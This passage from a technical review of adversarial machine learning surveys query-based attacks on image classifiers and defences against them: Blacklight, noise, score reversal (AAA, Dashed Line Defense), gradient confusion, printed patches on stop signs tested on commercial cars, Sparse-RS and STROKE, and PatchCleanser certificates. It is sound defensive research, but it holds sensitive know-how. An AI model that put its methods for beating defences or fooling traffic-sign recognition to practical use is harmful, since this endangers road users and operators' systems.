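A stricter threshold helps little. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 on CIFAR-10, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of pictures, and all six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) study the trade-off between detection and false alarms formally in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They derive upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of feature extractors, the part of a detector that turns a picture into a code or fingerprints.

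Blacklight slowed attacks, but Feng and colleagues estimate that, at commercial services' prices, the extra cost ranged from less than $1 to about $18 per adversarial example. These experiments do not cover the history-based detectors proposed since, including two from 2025.

### Adding noise

A service can disrupt gradient estimation by adding random noise to its scores. In the two-pixel example, with s = 0.1, the two answers along the direction (1, 1) were 0.264 and 0.144, which gave a slope of 0.6. If the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 0.05, an unlucky attacker could instead receive 0.194 and 0.214, estimate a slope of −0.1, and move the wrong way.

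If the noise in each answer has standard deviation σ and is independent of the rest, the error in the slope has standard deviation

σ / (s√2)

which is 0.35 here. With a step of s = 0.01, it would be 3.5. Noise that hardly matters to someone reading one score can therefore swamp the slope, because the attacker divides a small difference by a small step.

The attacker can recover the slope by sending each query n times and averaging the answers, which divides the error by √n. With 25 repeats, the error falls from 0.35 to 0.07, and a slope of 0.6 is again easy to detect. This takes 50 queries per direction instead of two.

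The Random Noise Defense (Zeyu Qin and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the picture before classifying it. An attacker who averages repeated queries then recovers the classifier's mean score around the picture instead of its exact score, but the slope of that mean is usually enough to guide the attack. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10 in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), with noise of 0.01 per pixel value, a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries. The success rate of Bandits, which improves on NES by reusing earlier gradient estimates, fell from 98.0% to 41.5%. Square Attack's fell only from 99.4% to 80.5%, probably because it changes whole blocks by the full budget, which produces score differences too large for the noise to hide.

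Honest users lose some accuracy. Javeri and colleagues measured a drop of one percentage point on CIFAR-10. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) found in *Dashed Line Defense* that noise of 0.01 made WideResNet-50 misclassify 2.6% of the ImageNet photographs it otherwise got right, and noise of 0.02 raised this to 4.2%. Adding noise to the raw scores instead, as a 2022 defence does, reduced accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.7 to 1.8 points on ImageNet.

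Neither paper measures how well averaging works against these two noise defences. The closest test is of random logit scaling, a 2026 defence that multiplies all the raw scores by a random factor between 0.5 and 10. When Javeri and colleagues averaged ten answers at a time, Square Attack fooled a defended ViT-B/16 on 36.2% of ImageNet photographs. Another adaptive attack, which did not average, fooled it on 23.6%. This fits the theory but gives little indication of how many repeats an attacker would need against plain noise.

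The tests also leave out label-only attacks. Noise in the image may slow these attacks down because it can flip the label near the decision boundary, where they make most of their queries. An attacker could counter the noise by repeating each query and taking a majority vote instead of averaging. But identical queries are the easiest pattern for a stateful detector to catch, so noise and detection might work better together than separately.

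### Reversing the reported scores

An operator can also mislead the attacker systematically, without randomness. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), by Sizhe Chen and colleagues (2022), does this by changing the scores after the classifier computes them. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy does too.

Attacks such as Square try to reduce the margin L, which is the top class's raw score minus the runner-up's. When L falls below zero, the class changes. The simplest version of AAA divides margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the reported values within each interval. With τ = 6, a true margin L between 0 and 6 is reported as 6 − L. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 2 and discards the change, even though it helped.

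If the reported scores always mislead in the same direction, an attacker can easily correct for this by raising the reported margin, which lowers the true one. Another version of AAA therefore uses a sine curve, with sections that mislead attackers who lower the reported margin alternating with sections that mislead those who raise it. Fu and colleagues bypassed this version by changing direction whenever the attack stalled.

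### Dashed Line Defense

Dashed Line Defense (DLD) tries to trap the attacker in both directions. It cuts each interval into many narrow strips and alternates between two rules. With the paper's settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin L between 0 and 6 comes back as

upper rule: 1.8 + 0.7L

lower rule: 1.8 − 0.3L

where 1.8 is hτ. The strips are only 0.12 wide, so a small change to the picture can move it from one rule to the other:

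| True margin | Rule | Reported by DLD | Reported by simple AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | upper | 5.23 | 1.10 |
| 4.75 | lower | 0.375 | 1.25 |
| 4.6 | upper | 5.02 | 1.40 |
| 4.5 | lower | 0.45 | 1.50 |

An attacker seeking a lower reported margin will move from a true margin of 4.9 to one of 4.75. Every true margin between 0 and 4.75 has a higher reported value, so the search stops there unless a single change takes the true margin below zero. If the attacker then looks for higher reported values instead, the search accepts a true margin of 4.6 but stops again, because every further reduction in the true margin lowers the reported one.

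The paper proves a bound for a variant that chooses between the rules at random, using the upper one with probability p. If the true margin starts at τ or more and each step changes it by less than ε, an attacker who accepts only lower reported margins succeeds with probability at most

p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

even with unlimited queries. For p = 0.5, τ = 6 and an illustrative ε of 0.5, that is 0.5¹¹, or about 1 in 2,000. In the experiments, plain Square Attack beat this variant on 29.8% of photographs with WideResNet-50. Many photographs must therefore start with smaller margins, or the attack must take larger steps, than the example allows.

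Fu and colleagues recommend the version with fixed strips because repeated queries expose the random version. Once an attacker has seen both values for the same picture, they know that the larger one comes from the upper rule, which moves in the same direction as the true margin. They say this takes five queries on average when p = 0.5, but it takes three, one to get the first value and an average of two more to get the other.

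They tested the defences on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries. All attacks were versions of Square Attack that differed in when they accept a change. The table gives the percentage of photographs that WideResNet-50 still classified correctly:

| Attacker's rule | No defence | Input noise (0.01) | AAA, simple | AAA, sine | DLD |
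|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only lower margins | 1.6 | 46.4 | 73.4 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| Reverse direction after a stall | 5.9 | 55.5 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 71.9 |
| Also accept half of the worse changes | 36.4 | 52.8 | 70.8 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1 | 56.7 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 60.9 |

Simulated annealing accepts many worse changes at first and fewer later. It is the most effective of the four rules against DLD, but DLD still keeps 60.9% accuracy. The worst cases for noise and the sine version of AAA are 46.4% and 36.8%. The ranking is the same on the two other networks in the paper. But simulated annealing is a poor attack even on an undefended model, where it leaves accuracy at 58.1%. DLD raises that by less than three points, which suggests that a better rule of the same kind could reduce DLD's accuracy considerably further.

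The tests also have a more basic gap, because they do not cover an attacker who knows or can work out τ and h. With these settings, the lower rule always gives values up to 1.8 and the upper rule always gives values above 1.8, so such an attacker can tell which rule applied and solve for the true margin. For example, a reported 0.375 gives (1.8 − 0.375)/0.3 = 4.75. None of the four attack rules uses this method.

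DLD leaves every label unchanged, but it can make the confidence scores nearly useless. With the usual conversion to probabilities, a true margin of 4.75 makes "hawk" about 115 times as likely as the runner-up, while the reported margin of 0.375 makes it about 1.5 times as likely. Because the labels don't change, DLD has no effect on label-only attacks, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Gradient confusion

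AAA and DLD look only at the scores. The gradient confusion defence (GCD) of Javeri and colleagues also uses the classifier's gradients. It searches for a set of reported probabilities that minimises

∇f · ∇f̃

where f is the true gap between the two highest probabilities, f̃ is the reported gap, and each ∇ is a gradient with respect to the pixels. If the product is positive, a small step that follows the reported slope downhill also lowers the true gap. If it is zero, the step gets nowhere, and if it is negative, the step backfires. The top class must stay the same, and the absolute changes to the probabilities may add up to at most 0.5. The exact problem is circular because the reported gradient depends on the probabilities that the defence is trying to find, so GCD solves an approximation.

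The paper reports attack success rates under the same limits as its noise tests, 0.05 per pixel value and 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of Square Attack fell from 99.4% to 30.7%, and that of SignHunter, another score-based attack, fell from 99.0% to 14.5%. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, Square Attack's rate fell from 97.9% to 33.8%. The sine version of AAA reduced it further, to 26.7%.

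GCD resists adaptive attacks better than AAA does. Javeri and colleagues tried two, one that averages ten answers and one that reverses direction after a stall. The reversing attack raised Square Attack's success against AAA to 40.5%. Against GCD, the two adaptive attacks reached 24.0% and 30.1%, both below the plain attack's 33.8%. GCD always gives the same answer, so averaging has no noise to remove, and the repeats probably used up queries. GCD's worst case is more fairly put at 33.8% than at the paper's 30.1%, because an attacker could simply run the plain attack. That is still below AAA's 40.5%, but by less.

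The explanation for GCD's success is less certain than the success itself. The direction that GCD exposed differed from the undefended one by about 25 to 28 degrees on average over a hundred steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images. For small random steps, the chance that the reported change has the wrong sign is roughly the angle divided by 180, or about 15%, so an attacker should still make progress. Javeri and colleagues argue that the errors compound over many steps, but they also say the angles do not establish why GCD did better against adaptive attacks.

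GCD doesn't reduce accuracy and adds about 15% to the time per prediction, but it distorts the probabilities more than any other defence in the comparison. On ImageNet, the absolute changes in the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for AAA. GCD's average exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, perhaps because GCD rescales the probabilities after the search so that they sum to one. The experiments include only score-based attacks. GCD keeps the top class unchanged, so it can't hinder an attacker who uses only labels.

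### What the operator has to control

The 2019 detector has to link queries from the same person, which it can't do if an attacker spreads them across several accounts. Blacklight avoids this problem, but every server that answers queries has to check the same record. Neither can protect a classifier that runs on a phone or camera in the attacker's hands, where the attacker can make any number of queries without the operator seeing them. Defences that add noise or alter scores can run on such a device, but they work only as long as the attacker can't read the true scores from its memory.

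Changing the scores is also a problem for the many users who rely on them. A clinic might send only uncertain x-rays to a specialist, and under DLD many clear cases would look uncertain. The problem is worse for a concept-based classifier, because its operator publishes the concept scores so that people can check them. If users don't need accurate scores, it is simpler to return only the class. The attacker then has to use label-only attacks, and neither DLD nor GCD protects against those.

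## Printed patches, and patches found by queries

The attacks described so far all require the attacker to edit an image file before the classifier receives it, but a printed patch reaches the classifier through its camera.

Papers on patches often merge three claims that need separate evidence: that a patch works when someone pastes it into an image file, that a printed patch works in a controlled camera test, and that a patch fools a product in ordinary use. The evidence for the first claim is by far the strongest, with tests on hundreds or thousands of photographs and many networks. Camera tests usually cover a few objects from a limited set of positions. There is little evidence about products, and most of the attacks failed in a test of four car models.

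### The toaster sticker

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a sticker that makes ImageNet classifiers answer "toaster" whatever else is in the picture. They looked for the patch p that maximises the average of

log P(toaster | A(p, x, l, t))

where A(p, x, l, t) is photograph x after the attacker resizes and rotates the patch as t prescribes and pastes it at location l. The average runs over random photographs, locations, sizes and angles. At each step of this white-box attack, the attacker pastes the current patch into a set of photographs in random ways, computes the gradient of the log-probability for each, and changes the patch's colours along the average gradient. Averaging over random changes of view is known as expectation over transformation, and Brown and colleagues adapted it from earlier work by Anish Athalye and colleagues.

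A small invented example shows the effect of the averaging. Two patterns give these probabilities of "toaster" in three views:

| Pattern | Upright | Turned | Far away | Average probability | Average log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.66 | −1.54 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.51 |

An attacker who considers only the upright view would choose A. The objective is higher for B, which makes "toaster" the top answer in all three views, even though A has the higher average probability. The logarithm of a probability near zero is a large negative number, so one view in which the patch fails completely lowers the objective more than a little extra confidence in the other views can raise it.

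The averaging also removes details that work only in one exact position. Suppose a black dot helps when it falls on one pixel of the photograph and hurts when it falls on the next. Over many random positions, the two effects cancel, so the average gradient doesn't favour keeping the dot. The patterns that remain help from many positions, and a slightly different camera angle is like one more position. But random placement doesn't prepare a patch for the colour changes that printing causes, and Brown and colleagues did not optimise their patch for printing.

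"Adversarial Patch" reports digital tests on five ImageNet networks, with patches of various sizes pasted at random locations in 400 photographs per size. In the black-box version, the patch was designed on four networks and tested on the fifth. The paper gives the success rates only as a plot. The patches worked far better than a picture of a real toaster, but a reliable black-box patch had to be much larger than the changes needed to fool one known network on one photograph. A patch disguised as a tie-dye peace sign kept much of its effect.

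In the best-known result, from the printed test, VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. This is a white-box result because VGG16 was one of the networks used to design the patch, and Brown and colleagues give no success rate over many scenes. They also tried the sticker on Demitasse, a phone app they had not designed it for. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. This only weakly supports their claim that an attacker doesn't need to know what type of classifier is in use.

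"Adversarial Patch" suggests that an ImageNet classifier learns to pick the most conspicuous object because it must give one label to a picture with several objects, and that the patch works because it is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. A concept predictor scores each concept separately, so this explanation may not apply to it.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked an object that a driver has to recognise. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as "Speed Limit 45". Their method, RP2, looks for the change to the sign that minimises

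λ × (size of the change) + (printing penalty) + (average loss for "Speed Limit 45")

where λ sets how much a large change counts against the attack. The average runs over views of the sign, as in the toaster attack, but these include photographs of real signs at different distances and angles as well as computer-generated variations. Real photographs can capture effects that a simulation leaves out.

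The printing penalty penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. For each colour in the sticker, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, then adds up these products across the sticker. A colour that the printer can reproduce exactly has a distance of zero to one of the printable colours, so it adds nothing to the penalty.

To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first optimised a change that could cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The changes gathered in the areas where the classifier was most vulnerable. The researchers then optimised again, with the stickers restricted to those areas and shaped to resemble graffiti or abstract art.

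They tested two classifiers that they had built themselves, LISA-CNN for American signs and GTSRB-CNN for mostly German ones. For the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle (up to 60 degrees). For the drive-by tests, they filmed it with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. A success means that the classifier gave the chosen speed limit:

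| Classifier | What covers the stop sign | Stationary | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster over the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Graffiti stickers | 66.7% | not reported |
| LISA-CNN | Abstract-art stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Abstract-art stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

These are strong results for a printed attack, but the samples are small. The art stickers' 100% success rate in the stationary test comes from 15 trials, and stickers that worked 90% of the time would do this about one time in five. Some of the successes were also narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, for example, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31.

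Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every picture to the sign by hand, a step a car would have to do itself, so that it matched the pictures used to design the stickers. With random crops that kept most of the sign, LISA-CNN predicted the chosen speed limit in 70% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 60%. Counting all wrong answers, the rates were 90% and 100%, and the other wrong answers could be just as dangerous on the road.

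A car's pictures are not cropped to a single object, so it uses an object detector, a network that finds and labels each object in a whole scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) recounts an early dispute about whether physical attacks work on such systems. In 2017, Lu and colleagues argued that realistic changes of view defeat most physical attacks. After Eykholt's team and others had fooled classifiers in real settings, Lu and colleagues showed that the stop-sign stickers did not fool the leading object detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of RP2 does fool a detector.

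### Tests on commercial cars

Commercial products are also harder to attack because the attacker usually can't inspect their networks. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) nevertheless reported that printed signs, designed without access to the car's system, consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions. The result is important, but success on one car is little evidence that the attack would work on others.

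Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They chose attacks meant to hide a sign from the car, and included the three that earlier papers had shown to transfer between networks in the physical world: RP2, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt all three with help from the original authors. They designed each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the results as stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign.

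Two of the cars could read stop signs, and three could read speed limits. This gave five pairs of car and sign, each tested with three attacks and two substitutes, or 30 combinations in total. The researchers drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars are anonymous, so the table calls them C1 to C4. It shows how many of the combinations worked:

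| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | C1, stop | C2, stop | C2 to C4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both worked in all three runs. The attack with the best published record never worked, although its designers had reported fooling a commercial car. A high transfer rate between research networks therefore poorly predicted which attack would work on a product.

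C2 is vulnerable despite the low average, because an attacker targeting that car can try several stickers and use the one that works. Two of the six stop-sign attacks worked on it every time.

Wang and colleagues propose that the cars' memory is one major reason for the failures. In a separate test, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four models still remembered the sign. A hiding attack on such a car has to work whenever the car could read the sign, because a single correct reading is enough for the car to remember it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

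Suppose an attack works with probability s at each of n independent moments. The chances of fooling the car are then

hiding a sign: sⁿ

making a sign appear: 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Over 20 independent moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one has only a 12% chance of hiding the sign from the car throughout. A false sign that works 10% of the time at each moment has an 88% chance of fooling the car at least once. The actual gap should be smaller because real video frames are not independent. A sticker that works in one frame will probably work in the next. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory in re-evaluating earlier attacks, some success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

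But memory can't explain all the failures in the car tests. All six attacks on C1, the only car without memory, failed, and both successful attacks were on C2, which has it. A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that stickers designed on a substitute network never fooled the car's own network.

The tests may also understate the danger to a car in traffic. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, roughly the distance at which the runs began. At 25 mph it takes less than five seconds, so it has fewer chances to read the sign correctly. In the example, cutting the number of moments from 20 to four raises the chance of hiding the sign from 12% to 66%. The researchers also left false signs out of the 30 combinations, although these should be the easier attack on a car with memory.

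They estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because they counted all the cars sold by five brands, one of which they did not test, and assumed that every model of a brand behaves like the one they drove.

### Patterns that survive a change of distance

As a camera moves away from a patch, each camera pixel covers a larger part of the pattern and averages the colours there. A fine black-and-white checkerboard turns grey, while a large black block stays black. Random resizing during training makes a patch somewhat robust to this averaging. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) go further in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, building the patch from clusters of same-coloured pixels.

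Before each training step, an algorithm called SLIC groups pixels that are close in both position and colour, and gives every pixel the average colour of its group. If the groups stay the same during the step, the attacker can calculate how changing one pixel affects the attack by replacing each pixel's gradient with the average for its group. For example, if a group contains only two pixels, with gradients of 0.4 and 0.2, both get 0.3. After the step, SLIC forms the groups again, and their boundaries can shift to wherever the attack works best.

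The attack aimed to stop YOLOv2, an object detector, from finding people. The researchers measured average precision, a detection score that they set to 100% for pictures without a patch. A patch of random noise lowered it to 92.2%, and AdvPatch, a well-known 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues, lowered it to 25.0%. The better of two cluster patches lowered it to 16.3%. Applying the clusters only after training gave 30.6%, worse than AdvPatch, so the gain depends on using them during training. The attack was also ineffective when the clusters were too coarse, with fewer than about 1,000 in the patch.

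For the physical test, Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, at distances of 2 to 9 metres and from a range of angles. They could swap patches without moving anything else, which makes the comparison much fairer than in most physical tests. The cluster patches beat AdvPatch at most distances and angles, though the results were erratic. But a screen produces its own light and uses no ink, so the test doesn't show how well the patches would work when printed.

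The patches failed in most cases with real people who moved and turned. The researchers also ran physical tests on detectors they had not trained the patches against, and found the results "not good enough to be reported". In digital tests, the same patches had transferred well to some of those detectors, lowering the smallest YOLOv5 model's score to 27.5%. The digital results would therefore have been misleading evidence that the patches could work in a physical black-box attack.

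### Searching for a patch without gradients

An attacker who can't compute gradients might try a ready-made patch from someone else. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, digitally pasted ten such patches into photographs. An earlier team had optimised the patches on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. The attacks succeeded on 46.1% of pictures with ResNet-18, but on only 7.0% with ResNet-50 and 0.7% with ViT-B/16. The success rate probably counts only pictures assigned to the patch's target class, since ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, so patches made for older networks hardly affected this vision transformer.

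An attacker who can query the victim model can fit the patch to it instead. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) extended the score-based random search behind Square Attack to patches. The search starts from a patch of randomly coloured squares at a random place in the photograph. Each query tests either a short random move of the patch or a new colour for a random square inside it, and the moves and squares become smaller as the search goes on.

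Random search suits this problem because the patch's position is a whole number of pixels, so there is no smooth slope to follow from one position to the next. These are the success rates on ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, with white-box results for comparison:

| Goal | Patch size (share of picture) | Query limit | VGG | ResNet | White-box, VGG / ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 20 × 20 (0.8%) | 10,000 | 87.8% | 79.5% | 98.3% / 82.2% |
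| A randomly chosen class | 40 × 40 (3.2%) | 50,000 | 72.7% | 55.6% | 99.4% / 94.8% |

When any wrong class counts as success, random search is almost as successful on ResNet as a white-box attack, which uses the gradients, and half of the pictures take fewer than about 440 queries. The same white-box attack with gradients estimated from queries succeeded on only 40.6% of pictures. Forcing one particular class is much harder without gradients. On ResNet, random search's success rate was 39 percentage points lower than the white-box attack's, even with five times as many queries and four times the patch area.

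The attack is much easier if the changed pixels can be scattered anywhere in the picture. With 150 scattered pixels, fewer than half as many as in the small patch, the search fooled VGG on every picture with a median of 25 queries. But nobody can put 150 separate pixels into a real scene, so an attack that might work physically has to keep its pixels together in a patch of fixed shape.

Croce and colleagues also searched for universal patches, which have to produce a chosen class in any photograph. Their objective is the same as the toaster patch's, but they use queries instead of gradients. The search puts each candidate patch at random places in 30 photographs and uses the average result. Every 10,000 queries, it switches to new photographs and places so that the patch doesn't depend on the old ones. With 50 × 50 pixels (5% of the picture) and 100,000 queries, the patches produced the chosen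 class on VGG in 70.8% of cases. Patches made on a single substitute model, a ResNet, and transferred to VGG did so in at most 3.3%.

All of these results are digital. The universal search averages over photographs and places but not over angles, sizes or printed colours, so there is little reason to expect its patches to work once printed and photographed. Adding those variations would be straightforward, but it would make comparisons between candidates noisier, and the attacker would probably need more queries.

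Stateful defences could also hinder the search for a patch. When an attacker searches on one photograph, more than 99% of the pixels stay the same from query to query, so a detector such as Blacklight should recognise the queries easily. A search for a universal patch could spread its queries over many photographs, which might make them harder to detect. Both predictions follow from how such detectors work, but the experiments with Sparse-RS do not test them.

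### Patches made of strokes

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, replace the square patch with thin rectangles that look like scratches or pen marks. Each stroke has a position, an angle, a length, a width and a single colour, so the search has only a few numbers to choose per stroke instead of a colour for every pixel. Like Sparse-RS, the attack requires scores:

1. Try 25 random strokes, one query each, and keep the one that leaves the original class with the lowest probability.
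2. Add more strokes in the same way until they cover about 1% or 2% of the picture.
3. Remove one stroke, try 25 random replacements, and use the best one if it lowers the probability further. Otherwise, put the old stroke back. Go on to the next stroke.

Strokes in the main tests are 24 pixels long. In the 2% setting they are 2 pixels wide, so about 21 non-overlapping strokes cover 2% of the picture. The replacement stage helps most when the area is small. In a test on ResNet-50 with slightly shorter strokes, it raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% in the 1% setting and from 95.6% to 99.4% in the 2% setting.

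With at most 10,000 queries, the success rates on 500 ImageNet pictures were:

| Victim | STROKE, 1% | STROKE, 2% | Sparse-RS patch, 2% | STROKE, chosen class, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.8% | 98.4% | 93.6% | 43.0% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% | 94.4% | 80.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.8% | 95.2% | 91.8% | 70.8% |

ViT-B/16, which ready-made patches hardly affected, was nearly as easy to fool as the other networks once the attacker could query it. The tasks differ, since a ready-made patch has to work on every photograph and the strokes only have to work on one, but the transformer is clearly not immune to small visible changes. Training on adversarial examples did not help. Two ResNet-50 models trained this way failed on every picture, after an average of 243 and 381 queries, compared with 796 for the ordinary ResNet-50. As with the diffusion attack, the reason may be that such training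 covers only small pixel changes.

The table's comparison with Sparse-RS is less reliable than it appears. Gupta and colleagues took the Sparse-RS figures from another paper, although their own rerun on ResNet-50 gave a similar 92.4%. The larger problem is that the two attacks limit area differently. Sparse-RS has a fixed limit for every picture, whereas STROKE stops adding strokes when the average area over all the pictures reaches 1% or 2%. That average includes pictures on which the attack has already succeeded with few strokes, so the hardest pictures, which determine whether the success rate is 93% or 98%, may get much more than the stated area. If half of the pictures need only one stroke each, or about 0.1% of the area, the search can cover 3.9% of each remaining picture before the average reaches 2%, unless it first reaches its limit on the number of strokes.

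STROKE's advantage in speed is clearer. On the same hardware, it took 0.22 seconds per picture on ResNet-50, the Sparse-RS patch took 0.77, and IMPACT, a 2025 attack that evolves several irregular patches at once, took 22.53. But STROKE and IMPACT used similar numbers of queries, averaging 796 and 839, and the number of queries matters more than this computing time when the attacker pays for each query or waits for a remote service.

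Gupta and colleagues also made a preliminary physical test. They photographed the altered pictures with a phone held 20 cm away without tilt, and classified the photographs with a ResNet-50. STROKE's success rate fell from 99% on the digital files to 46%, and IMPACT's fell from 85% to 52%. IMPACT may have done better than STROKE through the camera because cameras blur fine detail, such as a stroke one or two pixels wide. They reported no error rate for unaltered pictures photographed in the same way, so ordinary camera errors may account for part of both figures. The test also avoids most of the difficulty of a real scene, because the phone photographed a finished picture from a fixed position, not an object with strokes on it.

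## Defences against patches

A patch can contain any pattern, but it changes only one part of the picture. If the defender could cover that part, the classifier would usually still recognise the object. But the defender doesn't know where the patch is, or whether there is one. Some defences cover every possible place in turn and compare the predictions. This can produce a certificate, which is a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the class predicted for a particular picture. Other defences look for signs of a patch and then blur it or raise an alarm. These defences offer no proof, so their results cover only the patches tested.

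### PatchCleanser

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) showed how to get such a proof for any image classifier. It assumes that the attacker can place one square patch with any content anywhere in the picture, and has full knowledge of the model and the defence. The defender needs to know only an upper limit on the patch's size.

The defence blacks out square areas, called masks, and it needs a set of masks in which at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the masks move in steps of

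s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

and each mask is p + s − 1 pixels wide. A 32 × 32 patch covers 2% of a 224 × 224 picture. With k = 6, the step is 33 pixels and the masks are 64 pixels wide, so the first covers columns 0 to 63 and the next covers columns 33 to 96. A patch that starts at column 32 just fits inside the first mask, and one that starts at column 33 fits inside the next. Six positions in each direction give 36 masks, each covering about 8% of the picture.

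PatchCleanser then works like this:

1. Classify the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, find the most common prediction. For each mask that led to a different one, leave that mask in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second mask, and classify again.
3. If all the predictions under one of these first masks agree, return the class they agree on.
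4. If no mask passes this test, return the most common prediction from step 1.

A version with only four masks, A to D, shows the effect. Suppose a hawk photograph has a patch that only mask B covers. The classifier predicts "heron" under A, "hawk" under B, and "crane" under C and D. "Crane" is the most common prediction, so the second round tests A and B:

| First mask | With A | With B | With C | With D | Result |
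|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | heron | hawk | heron | heron | rejected |
| B | hawk | hawk | hawk | hawk | accepted |

The defence returns "hawk", although three of the four masks gave the wrong bird.

The proof needs one condition, which is that the classifier predicts "hawk" for the clean photograph under every pair of masks. (A pair can be the same mask twice, so this includes single masks.) If the condition holds, no patch within the size limit can make the defence return "crane":

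- Step 1 can't return "crane", because one of the masks covers the patch and restores "hawk".
- Step 3 can't either. Whichever mask comes first, one of the second masks covers the patch. What remains is the clean photograph under two masks, which the classifier labels "hawk", so the predictions can't all be "crane".
- Step 4 could return "crane" only if "crane" were the most common prediction and no other prediction passed the test. But the mask that covers the patch would then be among those tested. It would pass, because every picture under it is the clean photograph with two masks.

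The argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so the defender doesn't need to try out attacks and only has to check the condition on clean test pictures with known labels. The 36 masks form 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks, so with the 36 single masks the check takes 666 classifications per picture.

PatchCleanser usually needs less computation in use, since 36 classifications are enough when they all agree. Xiang and colleagues measured 0.67 seconds per ImageNet picture with a vision transformer. Fewer, larger masks reduced this to 0.08 seconds but also lowered the share of pictures with a certificate from 62.2% to 44.3%.

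### How many pictures get a certificate

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that meet the condition. These 2021 results are for the vision transformer, which was 84.8% accurate on ImageNet without the defence. Imagenette is a much easier, ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Patch size (share of picture) | ImageNet, accuracy without a patch | ImageNet, certified | Imagenette, certified |
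|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 96.4% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% | 95.3% |

This was a large improvement over the best earlier defence in the comparison, which certified 26.0% of ImageNet pictures against a 2% patch and classified only 54.6% correctly without a patch. Earlier designs limited each internal feature of the network to a small part of the picture so that a patch could corrupt only a few features, but this made the classifier much less accurate.

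The remaining 38% of pictures are not necessarily vulnerable, since a picture can fail the condition and still be safe, and the classifier gets about 16% of the pictures wrong even without an attack.

The certificate also depends on the defender's assumptions about the patch. In tests on 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the picture, 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle of that area, and 45.8% against two separate 1% squares. Guarding against two patches means checking sets of four masks, and 36 masks can form 58,905 such sets. Gupta and colleagues scattered about 21 strokes across a picture, which is far more than PatchCleanser can certify against in practice.

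The limit on a printed patch applies to its size in the picture, not its size on paper. Halving the distance between the camera and a sticker doubles the sticker's width and height in the picture, so a patch that covered 1% now covers 4%. The defender can allow for this with larger masks, but this lowers certified accuracy, which was 46.1% for a 64 × 64 pixel patch (8% of the picture) and 20.5% for one that covers a quarter of the picture.

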